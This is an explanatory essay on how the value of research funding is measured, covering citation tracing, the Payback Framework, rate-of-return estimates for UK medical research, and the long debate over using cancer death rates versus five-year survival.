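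Hindsight's planners wanted more than a count of events, so they asked economists to work out how much value each dollar of research had added to the weapons. The economists did not find a usable method, partly because more than 80 per cent of the events had been used in more than one weapon system, and they would have had to divide the cost of the research among those systems. The advances also worked only in combination. If the LANCE missile would have failed without any one of its 57 events, each event would be credited with the missile's full value, and the credits would add up to 57 times that value. A trace also does not show whether another laboratory would soon have had the same idea. The National Research Council concluded that attempts to trace innovations back have "rarely if ever" uncovered a direct flow from money to value.

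Because these studies leave so much to the investigators' choice, their tendency to favour whoever paid for them is a concern. The Department of Defense's study found that the department's research had been indispensable to its weapons, and the NSF's study found that non-mission research lay behind most of the events in its five innovations. This doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Each choice of technologies, time window and categories was defensible, and Hindsight was awkward for the Department of Defense in one respect, since the department was also spending heavily on undirected research. But a result in a sponsor's favour is weaker evidence when a rival could have got the opposite result with equally reasonable rules. Such results would be more convincing if two funders with opposing interests agreed on the sample and the rules before the tracing began.

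### What citation databases add

Databases that link grants, papers and patents remove much of the labour of tracing technologies back to research. *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* needed one main researcher, whereas Comroe and Dripps needed 200 consultants. Databases also make it practical to start with the research and work forwards, as Project Retrosight and studies of rates of return do using other methods.

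The researchers began with 18,197 papers from 1980 to 1984 that acknowledged funding from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which supports basic biomedical research. They collected the 760,516 papers that cited these, and then the 8,374,062 papers that cited the second group. They then looked for patents that cited papers in any of the three groups, and for approved drugs that those patents protected. This linked the research to 774 drug products, or 72 per cent of the products for which they had patent information, but they had this information for only 16 per cent of all approved products.

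Starting with the papers partly solves the problem of studying only successes, because it includes research that nobody used. Patents directly cited about 18 per cent of the original papers, and the median time to the first such citation was 11 years. Tracing backward from successful technologies could not have produced the 18 per cent figure, because that method leaves out the unused papers.

The 72 per cent is harder to interpret, partly because it depends on how many citation steps are counted. When the researchers left out the last group of papers, the number of drugs fell from 774 to 435, which is 40 per cent of those with patent information. The choice of time window affected the results of Hindsight and TRACES in a similar way. The study also had no comparison group. The last group contained about 460 papers for every original one, and a similar number of papers from another funder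 might have led to most of the same drugs.

Many of the links are also weak, because authors often cite papers they did not rely on. *Tracing the indirect societal impacts of biomedical research* (Jones and Hanney, 2016) describes an earlier study of the papers that cited 29 original articles. The original article was of considerable importance to only 9 per cent of the citing papers, and essential to 1 per cent. If 9 per cent held at every step, and the steps were independent, both links would be important in fewer than one in 100 two-step chains (0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.008).

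Sorting the important citations from the others requires the human judgement that databases were supposed to replace. Jones and Hanney had 15 assessors read 96 papers and record how the authors had used a particular reference. The assessors' opinions varied too much to be useful for tracing. For research articles, the team settled on the simpler question of whether the cited work was central to the paper's message, and told assessors to answer no by default.

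The NIGMS researchers looked more closely at one drug, Onpattro, which treats nerve damage in people with a rare inherited disease. In 2018 it became the first approved drug to work by RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. The researchers linked Onpattro to 129 papers and found that NIGMS had supported 86 of them, or 67 per cent. But 67 of the 129 papers came from the set they had started with, which by definition included only papers with NIGMS support. Of the 62 later papers, NIGMS had supported 19, or 31 per cent. The higher figure reflects better on NIGMS, which paid for the study and employed or contracted its authors.

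One family of patents behind Onpattro acknowledges support from an NIGMS grant to Philip Sharp, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that cells cut and rejoin RNA. This acknowledgement of funding is much stronger evidence of a connection than a passing reference two steps down a chain of citations.

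## Studies that follow funded research forward and estimate its return

In a forward study, evaluators start with a funder's list of grants and find out what became of each one, which avoids backward tracing's bias towards successes. Suppose a charity funds 100 projects at £200,000 each, and three of them lead to new treatments. Tracing back from the treatments would identify only those three projects, which cost £600,000 in total. A forward study would also include the other 97, so evaluators would compare the benefits of the same treatments with £20 million of spending.

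Hanney, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017), in *The impact on healthcare, policy and practice from 36 multi-project research programmes*, compared evaluations that had assessed the effects of each project. At the median, 35 per cent of a programme's projects had influenced policy, 32 per cent had influenced clinical practice and 27 per cent had improved health or health services. For policy, the range was 5 to 100 per cent. Most evaluators had simply asked the lead researchers, who have a reason to overstate their projects' effects. Evaluators in one English health region checked such answers against detailed case studies. They found that researchers did not generally exaggerate greatly, although the case studies often changed the assessment of individual projects.

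Forward studies can also come too early. When evaluators surveyed researchers funded by Australia's National Breast Cancer Foundation, 10 per cent reported an effect on policy and 29 per cent expected one. Many of the projects had only just finished, and nobody could yet say how many of the expected effects would occur.

### The Payback Framework

Evaluators of health research use the Payback Framework more than any other scheme, according to Banzi, Moja and colleagues (2011), in *Conceptual frameworks and empirical approaches used to assess the impact*, of health research. Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney first developed it to assess research on health services. It sorts the benefits of research into five categories:

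- knowledge production, such as papers and patents
- research targeting and capacity building, such as trained people and better-aimed later studies
- informing policy and product development, such as clinical guidelines and new drugs
- health and health sector benefits, such as longer lives and more efficient care
- broader economic benefits, such as exports and fewer working days lost to illness.

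Banzi and colleagues found that evaluators measured health and economic benefits less often than the other categories, because these benefits are harder to assess and to link to particular research.

The framework also includes a model of the route from a grant to its effects, much like the chain the National Academies committee described for the EPA. Evaluators read the grant application and the final report, count citations, and interview the researchers and the people who used their work. This detail helps them consider what would have happened without the research.

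A forward study can still favour successes if the evaluators choose which grants to examine. *Proposed methods for reviewing the outcomes of health research* (Hanney, Grant and colleagues, 2004) sets out a plan for 16 case studies for the Arthritis Research Campaign, a British charity. The researchers intended to concentrate on work likely to have produced results, and to shortlist scientists partly by the prestige of the journals they published in. This suited the charity, which wanted good stories for fund-raising as well as lessons for policy, but such a sample can't show how often grants fail.

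### Project Retrosight

Project Retrosight applied the framework to a sample drawn largely at random. In *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research*, Wooding, Hanney and colleagues (2014) began with 1,347 grants for work on heart disease and stroke, awarded between 1989 and 1993 by funders in Australia, Canada and the UK. They surveyed the lead researchers and used the answers to roughly estimate each grant's benefits. They then grouped the grants by estimated benefit, country, size and whether the research was basic or clinical, and picked at random within each group. Of the final 29 grants, 14 had looked unimpressive in the survey.

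A team in each country wrote the case studies, and outside experts reviewed them. A nine-person panel then scored every grant from 0 to 9 in each category, relative to the other grants. They scored separately, met for two days to discuss their largest disagreements, and scored again. The meeting was meant to clear up misunderstandings of the evidence while preserving real differences of judgement.

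| Category | Grants with some benefit, out of 29 | Mean score, basic research | Mean score, clinical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge production | 29 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Research targeting and capacity building | 29 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Informing policy and product development | 23 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Health and health sector benefits | 19 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Broader economic benefits | 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

All 14 clinical grants had some effect beyond academic research, compared with nine of the 15 basic ones. The team assessed the grants only 15 to 20 years after they began. Basic research usually takes longer to reach patients, so a later assessment might narrow the gap.

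A grant's score for knowledge production was almost uncorrelated with its scores for wider effects, which is the most important finding for intermediate measures. The correlation was 0.13 with policy and products, 0.12 with health and −0.05 with economic benefits, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Wooding and colleagues concluded that funders should not treat academic success as a proxy for wider impact.

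That advice is sensible, but 29 grants are too few to show that there is no relationship. A correlation of 0.13 in a sample this size is compatible, by the usual formula, with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.47. Mixing basic and clinical research also lowers the correlation. Basic grants scored higher for knowledge and lower for health, so the overall correlation could be close to zero even if the clinical grants that produced more knowledge also did more for patients.

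The team also looked for habits that successful researchers shared. The researchers had thought through how their findings might reach practice in all five of the clinical grants with the highest wider impact, but in only one of the four with the lowest. A difference this large would occur about one time in 20 even if there were no real connection, and the team considered many possible factors. The people looking for these factors also knew which grants had done well. The result is a good hypothesis to test in a larger study.

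The sample also had gaps. Only researchers who answered the survey were eligible. Of the first 28 picked, six declined and three more case studies were never finished. Researchers whose projects came to nothing may be less willing to talk about them.

One of the influential grants paid for an evaluation of a scheme that put defibrillators in all of Scotland's ambulances. The results shaped guidelines, and the evaluation's patients made up a third of those in a 1999 review of 37 papers. Wooding and colleagues credited the lives saved mainly to the scheme itself and partly to the evaluation. A panel can give such a grant a high score without deciding how many of those lives it saved or whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, but economists have to estimate both.

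### How to calculate a rate of return

Economists usually express the result as an internal rate of return. This is the yearly interest rate at which the benefits, discounted back to when the money was spent, exactly equal the cost. In the simplest case, a funder spends one unit of money now and society receives benefits worth B after L years, of which a share a is due to the research. The rate r then satisfies

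1 = aB ÷ (1 + r)^L, so r = (aB)^(1/L) − 1.

Suppose that £1 of research leads to benefits worth £20 and that half of the credit belongs to the research, so its share is £10. The return is 14.5 per cent a year if the benefits arrive after 17 years and 25.9 per cent if they arrive after 10. With a 17-year lag, the benefits would have to be five times as large to give the higher return.

If the research deserves only a quarter of the credit, aB is 5 and the return at 17 years is 9.9 per cent. The value is half what it was before, yet both rates of return look respectable. When lags are long, large disagreements about benefits produce only small differences in the rate, so it looks steadier than the evidence behind it.

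Some widely quoted figures measure the economic activity generated by research spending rather than the return from the research results. United for Medical Research, a coalition that campaigns for US health research funding, reported in 2025 that each dollar of National Institutes of Health research funding had generated $2.56 of economic activity in the previous year. This figure counts wages and purchases as the money passes through the economy, so it would have been much the same if none of the research had worked.

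### Crops and energy

The economist Zvi Griliches made the classic estimate in the 1950s, for research on hybrid corn. Experiments on corn genetics began in 1906. Almost no US farmers used hybrid varieties in the early 1930s, but more than two-thirds did in the 1940s. The National Research Council puts the return on the research at about 40 per cent a year. Griliches also compared the yearly benefit with the accumulated cost of the research, which gave about 700 per cent. The two methods give very different figures for the same research, so anyone comparing returns needs to check which method was used. Griliches knew that he had chosen a famous success, and compared his calculation to working out the profit on a productive oil well without counting the dry holes.

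Later evaluators of agricultural research found a way to include the cost of failed research. CGIAR is a network of international research centres that breeds crops for poorer countries. In 2003 David Raitzer compared the benefits of its best-documented successes with the cost of the whole network since 1960, counting no benefit from its other work. The benefits were about twice the cost by his strictest standard of evidence, and about 17 times when he accepted weaker evidence and projected benefits into the future. Most of the value came from new varieties of rice and wheat and from the control of one cassava pest. Even the lowest figure suggests that the network was worth its cost, but the size of the estimated return depends heavily on the evaluator's standards.

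In 2001 a National Research Council committee reviewed 22 years of US Department of Energy research. It estimated that the energy efficiency programme had cost about $7 billion and produced net economic benefits of about $30 billion. Most of the benefits came from three inexpensive projects on refrigerator compressors, electronic controls for fluorescent lamps, and window coatings that keep heat in. The benefits of the fossil fuel programme roughly matched its costs.

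As its counterfactual, the committee generally assumed that each technology would have arrived five years later without the department. It also kept a separate account of options, meaning technologies that were ready but would be profitable only if prices or regulations changed. For example, a plant that makes liquid fuel from coal may be worthless while oil is cheap but valuable in an oil crisis. A rate of return based only on benefits received so far leaves out the value of such work.

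### The British estimates for medical research

In 2008 Buxton and colleagues published *Medical Research: What's it Worth?*, funded by the Wellcome Trust and the Medical Research Council. The series of studies that followed is the most careful attempt so far to estimate the return on research in whole fields of medicine. It covers spending by government and charities and the health gains to people in the UK.

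Glover, Buxton and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research*, listed the measures that had probably done most to reduce harm from cancer: less smoking, three screening programmes, and treatments for breast, prostate and bowel cancer. For each, they estimated how many people had benefited between 1991 and 2010 and by how many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

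The total was 5.9 million QALYs. The team valued each at £25,000, roughly what the National Health Service is prepared to pay for one, which gives £148 billion. Subtracting £24 billion for the cost of care leaves a net benefit of £124 billion. The team credited 17 per cent of this to British research and compared that share with research spending 15 years earlier, from 1976 to 1995. The return was 10.1 per cent a year, well above the 3.5 per cent that the UK government requires of its investments.

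The team then changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Return per year |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1% |
| Lag of 10 years | 14.6% |
| Lag of 20 years | 7.4% |
| 10% of benefits credited to UK research | 6.1% |
| 25% of benefits credited to UK research | 13.0% |
| QALY worth £20,000 | 8.0% |
| QALY worth £70,000 | 18.9% |
| No benefit from reduced smoking | 2.4% |

The simple formula reproduces most of these figures to within a percentage point, so it can also be used to estimate the return when several assumptions change together. The return falls to about 3 per cent with a 20-year lag, a 10 per cent share and a QALY worth £20,000, and rises above 20 per cent with a 10-year lag, a 25 per cent share and a QALY worth £30,000. None of these values is outlandish. The return on past cancer research was probably positive, but the estimate of 10.1 per cent is much more precise than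 the evidence justifies.

The series estimated the health return at 9 per cent a year for research on heart disease and 7 per cent for research on musculoskeletal diseases such as arthritis. Public research can also lead companies to do more research, which benefits the wider economy. The 2008 report estimated this gain at 30 per cent a year, based on a small and mostly American literature, which brought the total return on heart research to 39 per cent. *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom* reports that a later British analysis by Sussex and colleagues put the economic return at 15 to 18 per cent, about half the earlier estimate. They found that each extra £1 of public spending was associated with £0.83 to £1.07 of extra private spending, some of it decades later. Grant and Buxton reviewed the whole series in *Economic returns to medical research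 funding* and gave a new total of about 25 per cent.

### Measuring the lag

The estimated return depends heavily on the assumed lag between funding and use. For heart research, lengthening the lag from 10 to 25 years cuts the health return from 13 to 6 per cent. In the cancer study, Glover and colleagues estimated the lag from 4,407 papers cited in clinical guidelines. The papers were eight years old on average when the guidelines came out. The team added about seven years for the time from funding to publication and from guideline to use, for a total lag of about 15 years.

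This method probably dates the start of the research too late, because people who write guidelines mostly cite recent trials of treatments and seldom the laboratory work that led to them. Half of the cited papers were no more than six years old, although the oldest was 88. Glover and colleagues called the method a gross simplification of a complex process.

Other starting points give very different time lags. Morris and colleagues, whose review questioned the familiar figure of 17 years, cite a study of highly cited medical discoveries in which the median time from first description to a highly cited paper was 24 years. They also found that the study behind one version of the 17-year figure had used a single number for a stage that took from six to 13 years. Allowing for that variation gives a total of 17 to 23 years. Evidence in favour of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack took six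 years to produce a standard recommendation, while doctors gave lidocaine to prevent irregular heartbeats for 25 years without evidence that it worked.

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, proposed recording the dates of 11 kinds of event, including the grant application, main publication, regulatory approval and first routine use. Evaluators could then compare the same stage across treatments without agreeing on where research begins. They tested the approach on seven treatments and found that it helped show where the delays were.

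The COVID-19 vaccines show how much the estimated lag between research and use depends on the starting point. In 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked how the wait for a vaccine might shrink from 17 years to 17 months. The first vaccines were in public use by that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But the lag was about three decades if counted from the early work on messenger RNA, which several of the vaccines used. An evaluator who used the shorter lag would also have to exclude the cost of the earlier research.

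### How much of the credit belongs to research

Many earlier estimates started from the total improvement in a nation's health and assumed that research had caused some fraction of it. A series of Australian reports by the consultancy Access Economics used 50 per cent. *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* (Glover, Montague and colleagues, 2018) notes that the consultants acknowledged having no evidence for this figure. The first report in the series also assumed that research improves health in the same year.

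The British teams addressed this problem by adding up the effects of particular treatments. Clinical trials had measured many of these effects, which is an improvement because a trial can show that a drug caused a health gain, though not which country's research deserves the credit. To estimate Britain's share of the credit, the cancer team used the addresses on the papers cited in the guidelines, 17 per cent of which were British. This share of citations would equal the share of the credit only if every cited paper mattered equally.

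The team conceded that some or even all of the treatments might have reached British patients without any British research, but thought the benefits would probably have been smaller or come later. Because the benefits were fairly steady over the 20 years, the team's 17 per cent is equivalent to British research bringing all of them forward by about 3.4 years. Nobody has measured how far British research actually brought them forward, but 3.4 years seems possible for a country with a large research base and is less than the five years that the American energy committee allowed.

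### When a few successes carry the total

Reduced smoking accounts for 65 per cent of the net benefit in the cancer study, and cervical screening and breast cancer treatments account for nearly all the rest. Without the gains from reduced smoking, the return is below the government's threshold.

Most of the total can reasonably come from one source, since a funder who backs 100 projects expects a few to pay for the others, and the cancer team counted the cost of the whole field. But the verdict on decades of cancer research then depends on how much credit research deserves for the fall in smoking, to which taxes, advertising bans and social pressure also contributed. Glover and colleagues replied that smoking was unlikely to have fallen as it did without evidence of harm, and that the government needed decades of such evidence to overcome resistance to new laws. They counted only the effect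 of reduced smoking on lung cancer, which makes their figure cautious, but they left out what the measures against smoking cost the rest of the economy.

The study of musculoskeletal disease partly tested this objection, since smoking has little effect on these conditions. Its 7 per cent return suggests that the earlier results were not due only to smoking. However, the team credited British research with 30 per cent of the benefits. With the 17 per cent used in the cancer study, the return would be only about 3 per cent. Britain may well have contributed more to this field than to cancer, but the 7 per cent figure depends on that assumption.

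### The return on the next grant

These figures are averages over everything a funder paid for in the past, so they don't show what extra spending would return, although advocates often quote them as a reason to spend more. Suppose a funder makes 120 grants of equal size. After 15 years, the best 100 return £4 for each pound spent and the other 20 return £1.20. The average is £3.53, or 8.8 per cent a year, but those 20 grants earned only 1.2 per cent a year. A finance ministry deciding whether to pay for another 20 grants needs the lower figure, which it can't work out from the average.

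Grant and Buxton acknowledge that their health returns are averages, do not guarantee similar returns in future and cannot show whether returns are diminishing. They still add these averages to a marginal figure, the estimated economic gain from an extra pound of public research, to reach their total of 25 per cent. They consider this reasonable, but the total should not guide a decision about new funding.

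The 10.1 per cent return on cancer research refers to research between 1976 and 1995. Spending then rose steeply, nearly doubling between the turn of the century and 2009. Glover and colleagues pointed out that the benefits would have to rise by a similar amount over the following decade to keep the return the same. With a 15-year lag, the research of 2009 would not have begun to show its main effects on health until about 2024.

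## Cancer research judged by deaths and by five-year survival

People have long judged American cancer research by two statistics, the death rate from cancer and five-year survival. A lower death rate is the outcome the research exists to achieve. Five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis, matters to patients, but for a whole research programme it is an intermediate measure, because it can rise even when patients die exactly when they would have died before. In the 1970s both statistics rose, so the research looked like a failure by the death rate and a success by five-year survival.

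### The 1986 verdict

Congress greatly expanded cancer research with the National Cancer Act of 1971. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency responsible for the work, later aimed to halve the cancer death rate by 2000. In *Progress Against Cancer?*, Bailar and Smith (1986) asked which measure would show whether the effort was succeeding.

| Measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
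| Cancer deaths, 1962 to 1982 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people, 1962 to 1982 | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| Deaths per 100,000, adjusted for age, 1962 to 1982 | 170.2 | 185.1 | +9% |
| Five-year relative survival, diagnoses in 1973 and 1978 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +2.4 points |

The first two rows overstate the problem, because the population was growing and ageing, and old people are much more likely to die of cancer. To adjust for age, statisticians work out the death rate in each age group and then average these rates, weighting each by that group's share of one fixed population, here that of the United States in 1980. The result is the overall death rate each year would have had with the 1980 age mix.

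Relative survival compares patients with people of the same age and sex in the general population, so that deaths from other causes do not make treatment look less effective. Without this adjustment, survival for patients diagnosed in 1978 was 40.1 per cent. The survival figures in the table cover only white patients and span five years, so they are not directly comparable with the twenty-year change in deaths. An official had told Congress that the country's survival rate was close to 50 per cent, and news reports did not always explain that this figure left out non-white patients.

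Bailar and Smith pointed out that choosing among such measures could convey anything "from overwhelming success against cancer to disaster". They chose the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined. It measures what people fear most, changes in diagnosis affect it less than they affect survival, and nobody can improve it by leaving out cancers with poor results. On this measure, they concluded that 35 years of work, mostly on treatment, "must be judged a qualified failure", and they wanted research to shift towards prevention.

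Colleagues had urged them to leave out lung cancer because smoking was driving up deaths from it. Excluding it changes an 8 per cent rise in the cancer death rate since 1950 to a 13 per cent fall. But deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had dropped for reasons that had little to do with treatment, so a fair test of treatment would exclude those too. With all three excluded, the death rate was 130.1 per 100,000 in 1950 and 128.9 in 1980.

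### The critics' replies

The *New England Journal of Medicine* printed many letters about the article. Vincent DeVita, the NCI's director, and David Korn objected that death rates reflect past diagnosis and treatment. The intensive effort had begun only in 1972, and many of the people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed and treated by 1975. Bailar and Smith answered that most cancer deaths come within two or three years of diagnosis, so any major improvement in survival by 1981 should have shown up in the deaths of 1983. Their answer addresses the time from diagnosis to death, but not the time a discovery takes to reach ordinary hospitals, which is usually much longer.

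Other critics objected to the use of a single average. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers showed that between 1950 and 1980 the cancer death rate fell in the age groups they examined below 50 and rose in those above. When they excluded lung, stomach and cervical cancer, it fell in every group below 65. They suspected that some of the rise among the old was not real, because doctors in 1950 had often attributed cancer deaths among the old to senility. Bailar and Smith replied by comparing the numbers of deaths. The rate had fallen by about 8 per 100,000 among people aged 30 to 34 and risen by 125 per 100,000 among those aged 65 to 69. The fall was larger as a percentage, at 31 per cent against 21 per cent, but the rise involved far more people.

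R. P. Wise of the Food and Drug Administration proposed counting the years of life lost before age 65. By this measure, the toll of cancer fell by 4 per cent between 1979 and 1984. Bailar and Smith objected that the measure gives no weight to deaths after 65. More data could not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much a death at 40 should count compared with a death at 80.

Peter Greenwald, who ran the NCI's prevention division, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned* that research had proved that tobacco causes cancer, and that society had failed to act on this knowledge. If he was right, the rise in lung cancer deaths was a failure of the whole effort against cancer but a poor measure of its research.

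Congress also asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), whether the gains in survival were real. For *Cancer Patient Survival* (1987), GAO interviewed groups of specialists about 12 common cancers and concluded that patients with 11 of them really were living longer than in 1950, though often by less than the published figures suggested. The largest gains were in rarer cancers such as leukaemias and lymphomas. Progress was slower against carcinomas, which make up at least 85 per cent of cancers. This helps reconcile the two sides, because a cure for a rare cancer can greatly improve its patients' survival but barely change the national death rate.

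### The 1990 committee's three kinds of measure

The Senate then asked the NCI to convene outside experts on how to measure progress. Lester Breslow chaired the committee and, according to The Cancer Letter, its members included Bailar. Its report, *Measurement of progress against cancer* (1990), found the existing measures generally adequate but wanted better information in many areas. The committee sorted the evidence into three kinds:

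- direct measures, which are mortality, incidence (the rate of new cases) and survival, including patients' quality of life
- portents of change, such as a fall in smoking
- advances in knowledge that may have an effect later.

The committee gave most weight to direct measures. Portents are intermediate measures, and the smoking rate proved a good one for lung cancer deaths. The share of American men who smoked fell from 52 per cent in 1963 to about 35 per cent in 1983. Researchers already knew that smoking caused most lung cancer and that the disease took decades to develop, so they could expect deaths among men to fall in time. In 1987 Bailar and Smith predicted this fall and wrote that it would "far outweigh all the advances in treatment since 1950". Bailar (2003) reported in *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* that men's death rate from lung cancer dropped by 14 per cent between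 1991 and 1999.

Advances in knowledge are much harder to interpret. In the 1986 correspondence, the oncologist Albert Braverman argued that the discovery of cancer-causing genes had given researchers their first specific data on what goes wrong in a cancer cell. Bailar and Smith had listed molecular biology as perhaps the latest in a series of disappointed hopes, after virology and immunology. Both sides knew about the same discoveries, but they couldn't estimate how many lives these would save because they had no record of what similar discoveries had led to.

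### The 1997 update

Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, extended the analysis to 1994. The age-adjusted death rate rose from 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 to a peak of 203.0 in 1991, then fell to 200.9 in 1994. They saw "little reason to change" the earlier verdict, although they acknowledged great improvements for children and young adults. Death rates from the main childhood cancers had halved since the 1970s, but children accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993.

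Rates were still moving in opposite directions at different ages. Since 1970, they had fallen by about 25 per cent among people under 55 and risen by 15 to 20 per cent among older people. When this happens, the choice of standard population affects how much the adjusted rate changes. Suppose the rate falls from 40 to 30 per 100,000 among the young and rises from 800 to 920 among the old. If old people make up 20 per cent of the standard population, the adjusted rate rises from 192 to 208, or 8 per cent. If they make up 10 per cent, it rises from 116 to 119, or less than 3 per cent.

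Bailar and Gornik used the 1990 population as their standard. They criticised the government and the American Cancer Society for announcing a larger recent decline using the 1940 and 1970 populations, which were younger. A standard close to the period under study is more sensible because it weights each age group roughly by the number of people in it at the time. Rates calculated with different standards are not directly comparable; the same 1991 peak is 203.0 with the 1990 population and 215.4 with the 2000 population.

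### How survival can rise while deaths stay the same

Survival is measured from diagnosis, so finding a cancer earlier lengthens measured survival even if treatment has no effect. This is called lead-time bias. Suppose a man's cancer will kill him at 70. If a doctor diagnoses it from his symptoms at 67, he survives for three years. If a scan finds the same tumour at 63, he survives for seven years and counts as a five-year survivor, although he still dies at 70.

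Overdiagnosis can distort survival even more. It means finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death, because they grow very slowly, stop growing or shrink. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients are alive five years after diagnosis, a survival rate of 40 per cent. Screening then finds another 1,000 cancers, all harmless. Now 1,400 of 2,000 patients are alive after five years and the survival rate is 70 per cent, but the same 600 people have died.

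South Korea came close to this in practice. Oke, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer*, describe how clinics there began offering ultrasound scans of the thyroid. Recorded cases of thyroid cancer rose fifteenfold over a decade, and the whole increase was in small tumours of a type that very rarely kills. A medical tourism website then advertised the country's thyroid cancer survival rate as the highest in the world. Oke and colleagues found no evidence that the scans had helped anyone, while many people had lost their thyroid function to needless surgery.

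England's National Health Service planned to have 55,000 more people a year survive cancer for five years by 2028. South Korea diagnosed more than 40,000 people with thyroid cancer in 2011, and nearly all such patients survive. A health service could therefore get most of the way to the English target by screening for thyroid cancer, which is the kind of problem Goodhart's law describes.

Bailar and Smith had stronger evidence of these biases from lung cancer screening trials, which compared people offered screening with a randomly chosen control group. The trials found more cancers in the screened group, at earlier stages and with much higher survival, yet overall mortality hardly differed. Later trials did find that screening reduced deaths from lung cancer, but the early results mean that a rise in survival is not enough to show that screening works.

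Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* recounts how Rudy Giuliani, campaigning for president in 2007, contrasted 82 per cent survival for prostate cancer in the United States with 44 per cent in England. American men had access to a screening programme that English men lacked, so many more of them were diagnosed early. The mistake is still common. *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading* (Downey, 2025) criticises a recent video in which Nassim Taleb and Emi Gal treat high survival among people with early-stage tumours as evidence for screening.

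Five-year survival also does not measure prevention, because it counts only people diagnosed with cancer. Deaths from cervical cancer fell sharply in the United States, partly because doctors used smear tests to find abnormal tissue and then removed it before it became cancer. Yet the American Cancer Society's *People Are Now Living Longer After a Cancer Diagnosis* lists cervical cancer as one of only two common cancers for which five-year survival has not improved since 1975.

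Survival is still a valid measure within a randomised trial of a treatment, because both groups enter the trial in the same way and changes in diagnosis cannot favour one of them. However, drug trials often rely on surrogate endpoints, which raise difficulties of their own.

### Whether gains in survival mean fewer deaths

Welch and colleagues (2000), in *Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?*, compared changes in five-year survival and mortality for the 20 most common types of solid tumour. Between 1950 and 1995, survival rose for all 20, from 3 percentage points for pancreatic cancer to 50 for prostate cancer, while mortality fell for 12 and rose for eight. If better treatment explained most of the survival gains, the cancers with the largest gains should have had the largest falls in mortality, but the correlation between the two changes was 0.00. Survival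 gains had a correlation of 0.49 with rises in the number of recorded cases, and Welch and colleagues concluded that the gains mainly reflected changes in diagnosis.

Deaths can rise even as treatment improves, if more people are getting the disease. *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates* (Maruvka, Tang and Michor, 2014) gives the example of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. From 1975 to 2000, new cases in the United States rose from 11 to 20 per 100,000 and deaths rose from 5.6 to 7.9. But deaths per new case fell from 0.51 to 0.40, and five-year survival rose from 47 to 70 per cent.

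They therefore divided mortality by incidence for each cancer and compared changes in this ratio with changes in survival. In the American data the correlation was −0.55, so cancers with larger gains in survival tended to have larger falls in deaths per case. The pattern was the same, and often stronger, in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Lichtenberg (2010) had already found a similar link after controlling for incidence. He estimated that better survival had cut American cancer mortality by about 15 per cent between 1976 and 2002.

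Overdiagnosis could produce much the same result, though. Deaths roughly equal new cases multiplied by the share of patients who do not survive. In the screening example, that is 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 deaths before screening and 2,000 × 0.3 = 600 afterwards. Deaths per case halve and survival rises from 40% to 70%, as if treatment had improved, but nobody lives longer.

Maruvka and colleagues recognised this and repeated their analysis using only cancers whose recorded incidence had not risen. The link remained, with correlations of −0.77 for American men and −0.56 for American women. This is good evidence that some of the gains were real. It does not completely rule out overdiagnosis, because recorded cases can stay level if doctors find more harmless tumours while dangerous ones become rarer. It also does not separate the effect of better treatment from that of earlier detection that saves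 lives. The correlation of zero shows that a rise in survival is a poor guide to whether fewer people are dying of a cancer, but it does not show that treatment had failed. GAO's conclusion that patients had gained, but by less than the survival figures implied, fits both sets of results.

### Deaths averted since 1991

By 2026, the cancer death rate and five-year survival had both improved. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) reports that the age-adjusted death rate fell by 34 per cent between its 1991 peak and 2023, averting about 4.8 million deaths. According to *Cancer statistics, 2026*, five-year relative survival rose from 63 per cent in the mid-1990s to 70 per cent for diagnoses in 2015 to 2021. The society calls mortality the best measure of progress, for the same reason Bailar gave. The number of deaths is still higher than in the 1980s, with about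 626,000 projected for 2026, because the population is larger and older.

The figure of 4.8 million depends on a counterfactual. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* sets out the usual method, which assumes that death rates would have stayed at their peak, reached in 1990 for men and 1991 for women. Statisticians apply the peak rates to the population of each later year and subtract the actual deaths. In a population of a million with the age mix of the year 2000, the peak rate of about 215 per 100,000 would mean 2,150 deaths a year. A rate 34 per cent lower would mean about 1,420, so the method would count about 730 deaths averted that year. Most of these people will die later, some of cancer, and the count does not measure how many extra years they lived.

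Rates would not necessarily have stayed at their peak. If they would otherwise have kept rising, the estimate of 4.8 million is too low. But the society blames smoking for the rise during most of the twentieth century, so part of the later fall reversed earlier harm. Measured from the lower 1970 rate, the fall is roughly 29 per cent instead of 34 per cent.

The method also doesn't show that research averted the deaths, because a decline can happen during a research programme without being caused by it. *Progress in cancer epidemiology* uses a similar calculation for the European Union and finds nearly five million deaths avoided between 1989 and 2021, about a third of them from stomach cancer. Bailar and Gornik attribute the worldwide decline in that disease to fewer people getting it, for reasons that nobody fully understood.

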